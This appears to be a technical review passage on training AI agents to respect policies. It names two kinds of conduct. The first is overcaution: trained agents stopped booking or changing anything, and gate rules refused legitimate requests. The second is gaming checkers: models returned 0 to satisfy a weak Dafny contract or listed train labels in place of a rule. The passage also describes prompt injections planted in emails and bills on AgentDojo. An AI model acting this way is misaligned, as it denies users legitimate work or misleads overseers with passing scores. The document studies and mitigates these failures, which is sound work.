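The experiments used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where text planted in emails, bills and other documents tries to misdirect the agent. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the training had four steps:

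1. The agent attempted each training task several times, with and without an attack, and the gate didn't intervene. This gave 2,351 runs.
2. Software replayed each run through the gate. Before every tool call, it rebuilt the facts known at that point and recorded whether the gate would have refused the call.
3. Runs that completed the task without a forbidden call became examples for supervised training. There were 158 of them.
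4. The same kind of run became the preferred answer in 113 preference pairs. The rejected answer was a run with a forbidden call on the same task, cut off right after the agent's turn that contained the call.

The cut focuses the training on the mistake. Without it, the DPO loss would also discourage harmless steps that came later.

On new tasks under attack, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. Yu also trained three control models from the same supervised model with the same preferred runs, but selected the rejected runs differently.

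| Rejected runs in the pairs | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| No pairs, supervised training only | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Runs with a forbidden call, cut there | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Any failed run | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Failed runs without a forbidden call | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |

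The controls show that the choice of rejected runs matters. When no rejected run contained a forbidden call, the pairs didn't reduce violations compared with supervised training. When about half did, as in the other two controls, violations fell to just over 20%. The main method still reached 6.2% in one training run with its number of pairs cut to match the last control, so that control's smaller number of pairs doesn't explain the gap.

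However, the gate that labelled the training runs also counted the violations in the test. The benchmark's own record of successful attacks is a more independent measure, and by that measure the main model has little or no advantage over two of the controls. A model trained without any failed runs allowed almost as few attacks and completed more tasks. The gate's extra benefit is therefore mostly a reduction in forbidden calls that don't achieve the attacker's goal. A bank would want to prevent those too, provided they should be forbidden. The gate is also more practical than attack labels, because a company can run it on ordinary records without knowing which ones contain an attack.

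Cutting the run at the forbidden call seems to help, though the evidence is weaker. With a cut at a random point, 16.9% of runs had a violation, compared with 9.2% for the matching training run of the main method. Yu tested the random cut in only one training run, and the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero.

The method needed very little data. With only 28 pairs, violations fell to 17.3%.

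### Transfer to other attacks and tasks

The improvement held when Yu reworded the attacks. With a template that hadn't appeared in training, violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0%.

In a harder test, Yu trained a model only on the banking and travel tasks and tested it on the workspace tasks, which involve emails, calendars and files. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for a model trained on all three suites. The workspace suite had its own policy and tasks, so the model must have learned something more general than the banking and travel rules. Yu suggests it learned not to act on a target the user hadn't named.

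Most of the improvement was in tools that the travel suite also uses. The share of runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and the share with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. Violations with a file-deletion tool, which training had never covered, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. Yu had seen the workspace attacks when designing the policies and the gate, so this tests new training tasks more than an unfamiliar kind of attack.

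The trained model works best with the gate still in place. The gate intervened in 8.8% of the trained model's runs, compared with 39.2% of the untrained model's, and stopped all the remaining attacks. The trained model also completed slightly more tasks behind the gate, 36.0% against 32.2%.

### Avoiding the tool instead of the violation

Gains on workspace tasks kept the average completion rate from showing a serious loss on travel tasks, where completion fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. Completion of the two travel tasks that required a change rather than a lookup fell from 64.3% to zero. Both needed a new calendar event, and the trained model had stopped creating calendar events. Allowed payments in the banking suite also fell, from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, though an attacker had requested some of the earlier payments.

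A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar trade. Its violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, and its completed tasks fell from 48.6% to 38.0%.

To distinguish good judgment from avoidance of tool calls, Yu built 41 pairs of situations. The two conversations in each pair were identical until the agent could use a tool, whose target was permitted in one and forbidden in the other. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model made the forbidden call in 56.1% of cases and the permitted call in 19.5%. After training, it never made the forbidden call and made the permitted call in 24.4% of cases.

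So the model had learned a real distinction for some tools, but all ten of its permitted calls were payments or emails. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, whether or not the policy allowed it. The test is also a little too easy, because 13 of the 41 conversations had appeared in the rejected training runs.

The most extreme case came from the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Yu first trained the model on successful, compliant runs, some of them from a larger model, and then on preference pairs:

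| Model | Tasks completed | Changes per run | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
| After supervised training | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| After pairs labelled by the policy | 31.7% | 0 | None made |
| After pairs with any failed run | 30.0% | 0.40 | 41.7% |

After the policy-labelled pairs, the model made no changes to any booking in 60 runs. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, because in some of them the right response is to change nothing. A developer who looked only at completed tasks and violations would conclude that this model was better than the untrained one on both counts. Only the number of changes reveals the problem. (The supervised model's 40.0% is flattering, since its training data included some of the test tasks.)

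A reward for success offers less protection on such a benchmark, because doing nothing counted as a success in almost a third of runs, whereas in the payment example it earned 0.

### When a policy verdict is informative

Yu identifies two conditions under which the gate's verdict is most useful for training.

The first condition is that some successful runs must break a rule. If every successful run is compliant, a filter that also requires compliance keeps the same runs. Nearly every successful run was compliant on the airline tasks, where only 10 of 189 successful runs without the gate broke a rule. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change often fails the task as well. Another model, gemma-4-26B, broke a rule in 17 of 98 successful runs on the same tasks, so a developer has to check this condition for the specific model.

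On AgentDojo, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a call that the gate would refuse, but in 26 of those 71 the refused call was the change the user had asked for. Without those 26, about 8% of successes broke a rule, which is closer to the 5% on the airline tasks. Because so few successes broke a rule, it's unsurprising that filtering for compliance added little on AgentDojo too. Supervised training on compliant successes left violations in 28.8% of runs, compared with 30.8% after training on all successes.

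The verdict gave much more information about the failures, and preference pairs can use that information. But the pairs need the second condition, that a guarded action must appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts.

A bank might allow its agent to pay only people the customer has named. If every rejected run ends with a payment and no preferred run contains one, the pairs are equally consistent with "don't pay strangers" and "don't pay anyone", and the second rule is simpler. This happened in Yu's banking suite, where the compliant training runs contained no legitimate payments. On the airline tasks, the rejected runs consisted mostly of the kinds of changes that the tasks required. By contrast, the model kept creating files as often as before, because no rule guarded that tool and the training runs contained 81 legitimate uses of it.

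Meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee success. The training runs contained 25 legitimate calendar events in the travel suite, but the model still stopped creating calendar events. Yu then rebuilt the pairs so that each tool had at most twice as many forbidden calls as legitimate ones. Overall completion rose to 43.9% with violations at 11.0%, but travel completion stayed at 16.7%, and the model still solved none of the travel tasks that required a change. Developers may need to train on pairs that differ only in whether the action was permitted, like the 41 in Yu's diagnostic test, but nobody has yet done so in this setting.

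### Replaying runs to test the rules

A rule that refuses legitimate actions makes tool avoidance worse, because it removes good examples of the tool's use from the preferred runs. Yu recommends a quick test before any training, in which the developer replays the untrained model's runs through the gate and looks for refusals of changes that the user requested. Each refusal includes the name of the rule that caused it.

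In Yu's own rules, the test found three that refused legitimate work:

- A travel rule allowed a new calendar event only if the user had requested some change, which the gate recognised from a list of words such as "update" and "schedule". One user wrote "add an event", and "add" wasn't on the list.
- The banking rule about known payees blocked a genuine bill payment, as it had in the NOMOS tests.
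- A workspace rule refused calendar events and a shared file because the user hadn't spelled out the exact title, guest or file identifier.

The first mistake alone would hurt performance at run time. With the gate on, the untrained model completed only 21.4% of travel tasks that required a change, down from 64.3%. Yu did not correct any of the three rules during training, so the experiments don't show how much correcting them would have helped.

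Yu and colleagues caught their reversed rule about overdue bills with a replay test. NOMOS uses a more lenient version, which flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. One rule on the NOMOS evaluation tasks refused 83.3% of the calls to a rarely used tool and passed. Yu and colleagues check every refused request, which suits training better because even a rule that is only occasionally wrong will mislabel some of the pairs.

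A developer should also check how often each rule's refusals are right, because a set of rules can improve results even when one of them is usually wrong. Reddy and colleagues checked this for four hand-written airline rules, which together raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A rule about cancellations refused 161 calls and was right every time, but another rule's refusals were right only 5% of the time. A reward based on that rule would mostly have penalized permitted actions.

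Looking for refused requests can't reveal rules that are too permissive, because these rules let through requests they should refuse. Yu's gate had several such rules, including the travel rule that allowed an attacker's calendar event. A developer could look for them by replaying runs in which an attack is known to have succeeded. Yu's rejected examples included 63 such runs, and the gate would not refuse any call in 29 of them.

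## How this relates to constraint-satisfaction fine-tuning

Constraint-satisfaction fine-tuning seeks a model whose outputs meet stated constraints while staying close to the original model. The phrase can cover three different things:

- Projection: finding the distribution closest to the original model that gives all its probability to compliant outputs.
- Constrained optimisation: making a model as good as possible at a task while keeping its expected rate of violations below a bound.
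- Training on checkable instructions: teaching a model to follow requests that a short program can check, such as a word limit.

A formal specification can supply the constraint in each case, but the guarantees are very different.

### Projection onto compliant outputs

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treated the control of a language model as a constraint-satisfaction problem. Its solution is a probability distribution over everything the model could write. Let *a(x)* be the probability that the original model gives to output *x*, and let *b(x)* be 1 if the output complies and 0 if it doesn't. The projection is

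*p(x) = a(x)b(x) / Z*

where *Z* is the probability that the original model complies. Violations get zero probability, and every compliant output becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/*Z*.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to pay a bill that needs an employee's approval. The original model pays at once 60% of the time and pays before asking for approval 30% of the time. It asks first and then pays 8% of the time, and 2% of the time it does this and also explains the delay to the customer. Only the last two responses comply, so *Z* is 0.1. The projection raises their probabilities to 80% and 20%, which keeps their ratio at four to one. The hard constraint that Bortolotti and colleagues added to their classifiers did the same to a short list of labels.

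A short proof shows that no other compliant distribution is closer to the original. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence. *KL(q, a)* is the average of *log(q(x)/a(x))* over outputs drawn from *q*. If *q* always complies, then *a(x) = Z p(x)* for every output it produces, so

*KL(q, a) = KL(q, p) + log(1/Z)*

The last term is the same for every compliant *q*, and *KL(q, p)* is zero only when *q* is the projection. A fully compliant model must therefore drift by at least *log(1/Z)*, which is also the original model's semantic loss. This minimum is 2.3 if the original model complies 10% of the time and 0.1 if it complies 90% of the time.

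Khalifa and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers constraints on the outputs as a group. For example, a developer might require every text to be about sports and half of the texts to mention a woman. A checker that evaluates one text at a time could not enforce the second requirement.

The projection is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because the formula gives the probability of a complete output, while a language model generates one token at a time. Choosing the first token correctly requires knowing how likely each candidate is to lead to a compliant output.

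Rejection sampling avoids this problem. The model writes complete answers until one passes the checker, and the accepted answers follow the projection exactly. But this takes 1/*Z* attempts on average, which is 10 for the bank's assistant and 1,000 for a model that complies 0.1% of the time. It also works only if the checker can test an answer before the answer has any effect, since a bank can't discard a payment it has already sent.

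Training can reduce the number of attempts needed to get a valid output. Khalifa and colleagues sample outputs from a model, discard those that violate the constraints, and weight the rest to correct for the difference between the sampling model and the projection. They train a copy of the model on the weighted outputs and use it as the new sampler once it is closer to the projection than the current one. The simplest version samples only from the original model and amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the answers that passed.

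The trained model only approximates the projection, so it can still break the rule. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) therefore trains a model towards the projection and then applies rejection sampling to its outputs. Every accepted answer complies, and fewer are rejected than without the training, just as Yu's gate intervened less often after training.

### What a drift penalty does to the odds

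Reinforcement learning doesn't mention a projection, but it leads to something close to one. Suppose a compliant output earns 1 and a violation earns 0, and the developer penalizes drift with strength *β*. Training then tries to find the policy *π* (the model's distribution over outputs) that maximises

*J(π) = (probability that π complies) − β KL(π, a)*

To find the best policy, define a new distribution

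*p_β(x) = a(x) e^(b(x)/β) / Z_β*

where *Z_β* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *b(x) = β log(p_β(x)/a(x)) + β log Z_β*. The probability of complying is the average of *b(x)* over the policy's outputs, so substituting this expression into the objective and cancelling *a(x)* leaves

*J(π) = β log Z_β − β KL(π, p_β)*

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when *π* equals *p_β*. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) gives this result for any reward. The result doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

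The ideal policy multiplies the weight of each compliant output by *e^(1/β)* and leaves the weight of each violation unchanged, so the odds of compliance rise by the same factor. For the bank's assistant, the original odds are 1 to 9. At *β* = 1 they become 2.72 to 9, or a probability of about 23%. The table gives the ideal probabilities for several values of *β*.

| Response | Original | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | Projection |
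|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | 60% | 51.2% | 9.4% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Pays, then asks for approval | 30% | 25.6% | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Asks for approval, then pays | 8% | 18.6% | 68.7% | 79.97% | 80% |
| Explains the delay, asks, then pays | 2% | 4.6% | 17.2% | 19.99% | 20% |
| Total compliance | 10% | 23% | 86% | 99.96% | 100% |

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ideal policy approaches the projection as *β* approaches zero. But *e^(1/β)* is finite for any *β* above zero, so the ideal policy can still produce any violation that the original model could. At *β* = 0.1, a bank with 10,000 such requests a day would still send about four payments without approval. Increasing the reward doesn't change this, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving *β*.

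The remaining violations are also unevenly spread across prompts. With *β* = 0.1, ideal compliance is 99.96% on a prompt where the original model complied 10% of the time, 95.7% where it complied one time in a thousand, and 2.2% where it complied one time in a million. So a reward that looks strong enough on ordinary requests may do little on unusual ones.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as a belief update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which outputs are good. For absolute rules, such as a ban on curse words, they recommend the projection as the target instead. They also separate choosing a target distribution from training the model to reach it. If the specification is bad, the target will be wrong, and better training can't correct that.

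### Where real training departs from the ideal

Some developers set *β* to zero. The objective then measures only compliance, so a model that always gives the same compliant answer gets the same score as the projection. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this loss of variety "distribution collapse".

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, describe idealised training with the penalty in place. It would start from the original model, move through the table from left to right, and stop at the column for its own *β*. The ratio between the two compliant responses would stay at four to one throughout. If a real model stops explaining the delay to customers, the compliance reward didn't require that change.

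Kruszewski and colleagues argue that such losses happen because reinforcement learning measures the model's distance from its target, the projection, as *KL(model, projection)*. By this measure, a model that always asks for approval but never explains the delay is close to the projection, at 0.22. The reverse measure, *KL(projection, model)*, is infinite because the model gives zero probability to a response that the projection sometimes produces.

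Supervised training on filtered answers minimises *KL(projection, model)*, which has the opposite weakness. If a model keeps both compliant responses in the right ratio but breaks the rule 10% of the time, *KL(projection, model)* is only 0.11, while *KL(model, projection)* is infinite. Supervised training therefore tends to preserve variety but tolerate some violations, while reinforcement learning tends to remove violations along with some of the variety.

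Kruszewski and colleagues built a method that can minimise either distance or a compromise between the two, and tested it on proofs in Lean. A single attempt was most likely to succeed with settings close to reinforcement learning, while settings close to supervised training gave the best chance of at least one success in 256 attempts and beat all the earlier methods on that measure. A bank probably doesn't mind if its assistant always words a request for approval the same way. Variety matters more for a hard proof, where a rare approach may be the only one that works.

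Real training can also cause more drift than compliance requires. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made it better at solving problems but substantially worse at predicting reference solutions it hadn't seen. The projection would make every correct program more likely, so it should improve those predictions if the reference solutions pass the tests.

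A small *β* also doesn't guarantee that the model gets close to the ideal. With a pass-or-fail reward, the value of 0.001 that Elkoussy and Perez used would multiply the odds of compliance by *e^1000*, yet their trained model broke some rules. The formula fits their experiment only loosely, because they used a graded reward and group-relative training rescales rewards. But a larger reward would hardly have helped. The model was more likely limited by how much it could learn from its own attempts.

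### When the original model never complies

If the original model never complies, *Z* is zero and the projection doesn't exist. The drift-penalty formula fails too, because multiplying odds of zero by any finite number still gives zero.

In practice, a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so *Z* is rarely exactly zero. But a tiny *Z* is still a problem if training has to find compliant outputs by sampling. If the model complies one time in a million, a run with 100,000 prompts and 16 attempts at each would find one or two compliant answers on average. The other attempts get zero reward, so the model learns almost nothing from them, as happened with Zhou and colleagues' smaller model without supervised training.

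One solution is to choose prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains on mathematics problems a model solved in at most 6 of 128 attempts. It tests on problems the model never solved, but the looser limit for training keeps some successes to learn from. This doesn't help a bank if the model never follows the rule that matters most. The bank would then need a demonstration like Li and Shi's.

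### Bounds on expected violation

In constrained optimisation, the main goal is to do a task well, and compliance is a condition. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, state the problem as

*minimise (task loss) subject to (expected violation) ≤ ε*

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts example answers. The expected violation is the average of 1 minus the compliance score, which ranges from 0 to 1. Bhatt and colleagues get their scores for safety and truthfulness from a language model, but a formal checker could supply the scores instead.

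A standard way to handle such a condition is to add it to the loss as a penalty, giving *(task loss) + λ × (expected violation)*, where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If *λ* is too low, the model breaks the rule more often than the bound allows, and if it is too high, the model gives up more task performance than necessary.

The two terms can conflict. Suppose a bank trains its assistant on employees' past conversations, and some employees skipped the identity check. The task loss rewards the assistant for copying them, while the violation term penalizes it. Bhatt and colleagues deal with this by weighting the terms separately for each prompt:

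1. The model writes several answers, and the judge scores them.
2. If the scores are high and similar, training mostly copies the example answer.
3. If the scores are low or vary a lot, training gives more weight to the judge's feedback.
4. If the scores stay very low, training replaces the example with a refusal or an admission of uncertainty.

When the model never complies with the constraints, the last step teaches it to refuse. Refusing is sensible for a request to build a weapon, but a customer who wants to pay a bill needs the assistant to ask for approval, and training on a refusal doesn't teach it to do that.

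This method reduced harmful and invented answers on general and biomedical instructions while keeping task performance competitive. However, *ε* doesn't appear in the rule that updates the weights, so the method encourages compliance without enforcing any particular bound. A developer who needs a violation rate below 1% still has to measure it after fine-tuning.

Even an enforced bound on the average permits individual violations. With *ε* at 1%, the assistant may send 100 unapproved payments in every 10,000. If 1% of requests come from customers who write in Welsh, the assistant could break the rule for all of them and still meet the bound by following it for everyone else. Separate bounds for each group and each rule would prevent this, but only for the groups that the developer thought of. A bound that holds on the training prompts may also fail when customers make new kinds of requests.

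An average is the right measure for some requirements, as in the example of texts that mention women. Similarly, a bank might want its assistant to refer no more than 5% of cases to an employee, and no single referral would violate that limit.

Bounds and drift penalties are closely related. If the only objective is to stay close to the original model, Khalifa and colleagues' theorem gives a best policy of the same form as *p_β* for any required level of compliance. For a prompt on which the model originally complied 10% of the time, a 1% bound on violations corresponds to a *β* of about 0.147, and a bound of zero gives the projection. With *β* at 0.147, a prompt on which the model originally complied 0.1% of the time would reach only 47% compliance. Using one *β* for all prompts therefore sets different bounds for prompts with different original compliance rates.

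### Instructions that a program can check

Users often add small constraints to a request, such as "answer in under 100 words" or "don't use the word 'very'". A few lines of code can check each of these, so they are easy to use in reinforcement learning, as Lambert and colleagues did in *Tülu 3*. The usual test was IFEval, which has 25 types of constraint. By 2025 many leading models scored over 80% on it.

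Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned those 25 types and little else. They built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, such as using two statements for every question or writing every *N*th word in French. Its 300 test prompts combine these constraints with real users' requests, and people checked that each combination made sense. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%.

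For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 types of constraint, with a program to check each one, and added the 25 from IFEval. They attached up to six constraints to each prompt and never combined constraints that contradict one another. The reward was a weighted sum of the constraints satisfied, and the model made 16 attempts at each prompt. The table shows the results for three models that had already learned to follow instructions.

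| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (after DPO) | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

The gains on IFBench are good evidence that the models learned something beyond the constraints they trained on. But IFBench's new constraints test many of the same basic skills, such as counting and copying, that Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to teach because models lacked them. The training also made some models' answers worse in other respects.

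Several smaller experiments show what helps a model generalise. Training with five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although the test prompts never had more than three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range alone. So a bank that trains an assistant on a $10,000 approval limit should probably vary the limit in training, in case the real limit changes.

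Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with group-relative training, using the same prompts and checking programs. The table gives the scores after training.

| Starting model and method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, then DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| Supervised model, then group-relative training | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| DPO model, then more DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| DPO model, then group-relative training | 89.7% | 30.6% |

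Group-relative training beat DPO by 9 to 10 points on familiar constraints. On new constraints it led by 3.4 points in one comparison and 1.3 (about four prompts out of 300) in the other, so this experiment gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning generalises better than DPO. The two methods also used different training data, since the DPO pairs came from other models' answers and group-relative training used the model's own.

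Scores on IFBench have risen a lot since then. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that released the benchmark, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Opus 4.7, was near the top of a broad index of ability. Grok 4.3 now leads Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the test, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, so it still fails about one prompt in six.

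The Claude scores suggest that following exact instructions is partly separate from general ability. Declan Jackson, who works on the leaderboard, told Ai2 that training on other skills, such as coding, rarely improves instruction following. That fits the bank experiments, where capable models broke simple approval rules.

### Adding a judge for style and content

Many instructions, such as a request for a friendly tone, can't be checked by a short program. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check "soft" ones such as style. Half of the reward depends on passing all the hard constraints and half on passing all the soft ones.

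To make the constraints realistic, a language model read existing answers and wrote constraints that each answer already satisfied, so every instruction had at least one known compliant answer. This produced about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints were soft.

Training raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3's supervised model from 68.4% to 84.5%. The full Tülu 3, which had much more training from the same starting point, scored 79.7%. The training data contained only single requests in English, but the model improved on conversations in several languages and on instructions from a system prompt, where a company would normally put its rules. Its score on the system-prompt test rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. It also improved on most types of IFEval constraint absent from training.

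Peng and colleagues then changed who did the checking. Multi-IF tests conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Checker during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ for soft ones | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
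| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft ones | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71.0% |

When code was the only checker, the model did worse on CFBench than before training. Peng and colleagues point out that this version left most of the constraints in the data unchecked. The comparison therefore shows only that a developer shouldn't leave most of the request unchecked, not that programs are poor checkers.

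The judge, QwQ, was unreliable. In a separate test, it picked the better of two answers in only 48.1% of the cases that depended on a soft constraint, presumably because ties counted as errors. Waiting for its judgments also took about 80% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ's judgments needed one processor instead of eight, but the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval instead of 84.5%.

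### Specifications as a source of constraints

Training from specifications is one way to supply *b(x)*, the function that separates compliant outputs from violations. The mathematics is the same whether the function counts words or runs a theorem prover. The practical differences are in where the constraint comes from, how long it holds and how much reasoning it takes to check.

| Constraint | Source | How long it holds | What checking takes |
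|---|---|---|---|
| An answer of under 100 words | The user's request | One answer | Counting |
| Approval before each payment | The bank's policy | Every conversation, until the policy changes | Reading the trace and the bank's records |
| The contract of a transfer function | The program's developer | Every permitted input, while the program is in use | A proof, which may time out |
| Every sparrow is a bird | A theory of the field | Until experts revise the theory | Comparing answers and applying rules |

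The source of a constraint determines whether the model can read it. A word limit is in the prompt, so a model can learn the general skill of following limits, and IFBench can test that skill with new ones. A bank's rule may appear only in the checker, in which case the model can learn it as a habit, and a test on the same rule can't distinguish that habit from a general ability to follow rules. If the bank puts its rules in the prompt and varies them during training, its policy becomes more like a checkable instruction. *Logic-VLA* did this with formulas for its simulated quadcopter.

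Training a model to follow a constraint is most useful when the constraint lasts. For example, a bank's rule that applies to every payment is worth learning, at least until the bank changes it, but one user's request for a response under 100 words shouldn't limit the length of every later response.

The amount of reasoning a check requires matters because the formulas assume that *b(x)* is always 0 or 1. A word count check always returns one of these values, but a program verifier may time out and return neither. The developer's choice of how to count timeouts then becomes part of the target. Longer checks also increase the compute needed for each attempt, which is a serious problem when only one attempt in a thousand complies.

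Policies also have to be translated into specifications, a step that a word limit hardly needs, and translation errors affect the methods differently. For example, NOMOS compiled an airline rule that blocked permitted cabin upgrades for basic economy passengers. The projection would give every such upgrade a probability of zero under that rule. A finite reward would leave some of them possible, for the same reason that it leaves some violations possible.

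## When the checker is satisfied and the requirement is not

Specification gaming means passing the checker without meeting the requirement. A model can do this without intending to, because training reinforces any answer that passes. A mistranslated rule can cause it, as can four other problems, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Example at a bank | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is too weak | A contract requires only that a new balance not be negative, so a function that sets every balance to zero passes | Audit the specifications |
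| The check is incomplete | A checker tests a fee rule on ten known customers, so a list of their ten fees passes | Vary the form of the task |
| The checker has a bug or too few tests | A payment call contains two amounts, and the checker reads only one | Fuzz the checker |
| The specification leaves out quality | A reply stays under the word limit but doesn't answer the customer | Calibrate the reward against reference answers |

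### Weak specifications

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis by Max Tan, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems in Dafny. Each prompt contained a description in English, a formal contract and an empty function for the model to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if it met the contract and 0.1 if it only compiled. To prevent cheating, software gave 0 to any program that changed the contract or made the verifier skip the proof.

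The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then read the model's programs for the five held-out problems that the software had logged. In one, about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program always returned 0. The proof was valid and the model hadn't changed the contract, so the software detected no cheating.

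In another problem, the model had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The contract defined a helper function that computed *a × b − a − b + 1* and required the model's function to return the same value, so the model called the helper. The program gave the right answer, but it was useless as practice because the model earned full reward for copying the helper's name from the prompt. The 0.1 reward for compiling also encouraged short templates that compiled but proved nothing.

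With only five problems logged, it's unclear how much of the 0.581 came from flaws like these.

To address this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny problems from a wider collection on how well the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it revealed, and how hard the problem was. Tan kept 1,149 of them and repeated the training. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to only 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Tan also removed easy problems and changed the answer format, so the lower reward doesn't measure how much gaming there had been before.

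The audit made the reward more accurate but also rarer, which is a problem for group-relative training. A 30-billion-parameter model did better on the audited problems when it could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times. The share it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1% over training. But it rarely used the extra attempts well, since 87 of its 90 logged successes on held-out problems came on the first try.

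Tan concludes that "the data distribution is part of the reward function", so developers should audit the problems as carefully as the reward code. They could automate part of this audit by submitting a few trivial programs for every problem before training, such as one that returns 0 and one that calls each helper, and rejecting any contract that one of them satisfies.

### Incomplete checks

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether the labels come out right. It doesn't compare the text with a reference, because the same rule can be written in many ways. A list of the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound,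 train 1 is eastbound", therefore passes too.

The GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models sometimes gave such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Harder puzzles led to far more of them, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. More reasoning also led to far more, with GPT-5-mini giving none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Some answers phrase the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it contains car 0_1, or car 1_1" and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to hide the shortcut. That's possible, but the model was prompted to give a rule, so it may just have been following the format.

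Helff and colleagues expose the lists by renaming every train and car, leaving colours and other properties unchanged, and applying the same answer again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can use it on closed models.

Renaming the trains also works as a remedy. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the ordinary checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the reward and performance on renamed trains opened partway through training and kept growing, while with the renaming checker it stayed near zero. This is much better evidence that the checker causes the shortcut than the comparison between GPT-5 and older models, which differ in many other ways.

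The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle. Renaming also wouldn't catch a list that identifies each train by its properties, such as "a train with a red car and three wheels, or one with a blue car and two". Testing the answer on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would catch most such lists.

### Faulty checkers

Even if the specification is right, the program that checks answers against it may have a bug. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, recommends looking for such bugs before training by fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many awkward answers to see which wrong ones it accepts. For arithmetic, tool calls and short programs, Ray wrote checkers with common mistakes, along with a stricter version of each. When the faulty version accepts an answer that the strict version rejects, the developer knows where to look for the bug.

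The faulty checkers accepted 83.2% of wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none of the same cases. These totals mean little, because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the strict versions to fix them. It's more useful to see which fixes mattered. For tool calls, Ray added one check at a time:

| Latest check added | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
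|---|---|
| The required fields are present | 437 |
| The call names the right tool | 374 |
| The values are right | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The output contains nothing except the call | 0 |

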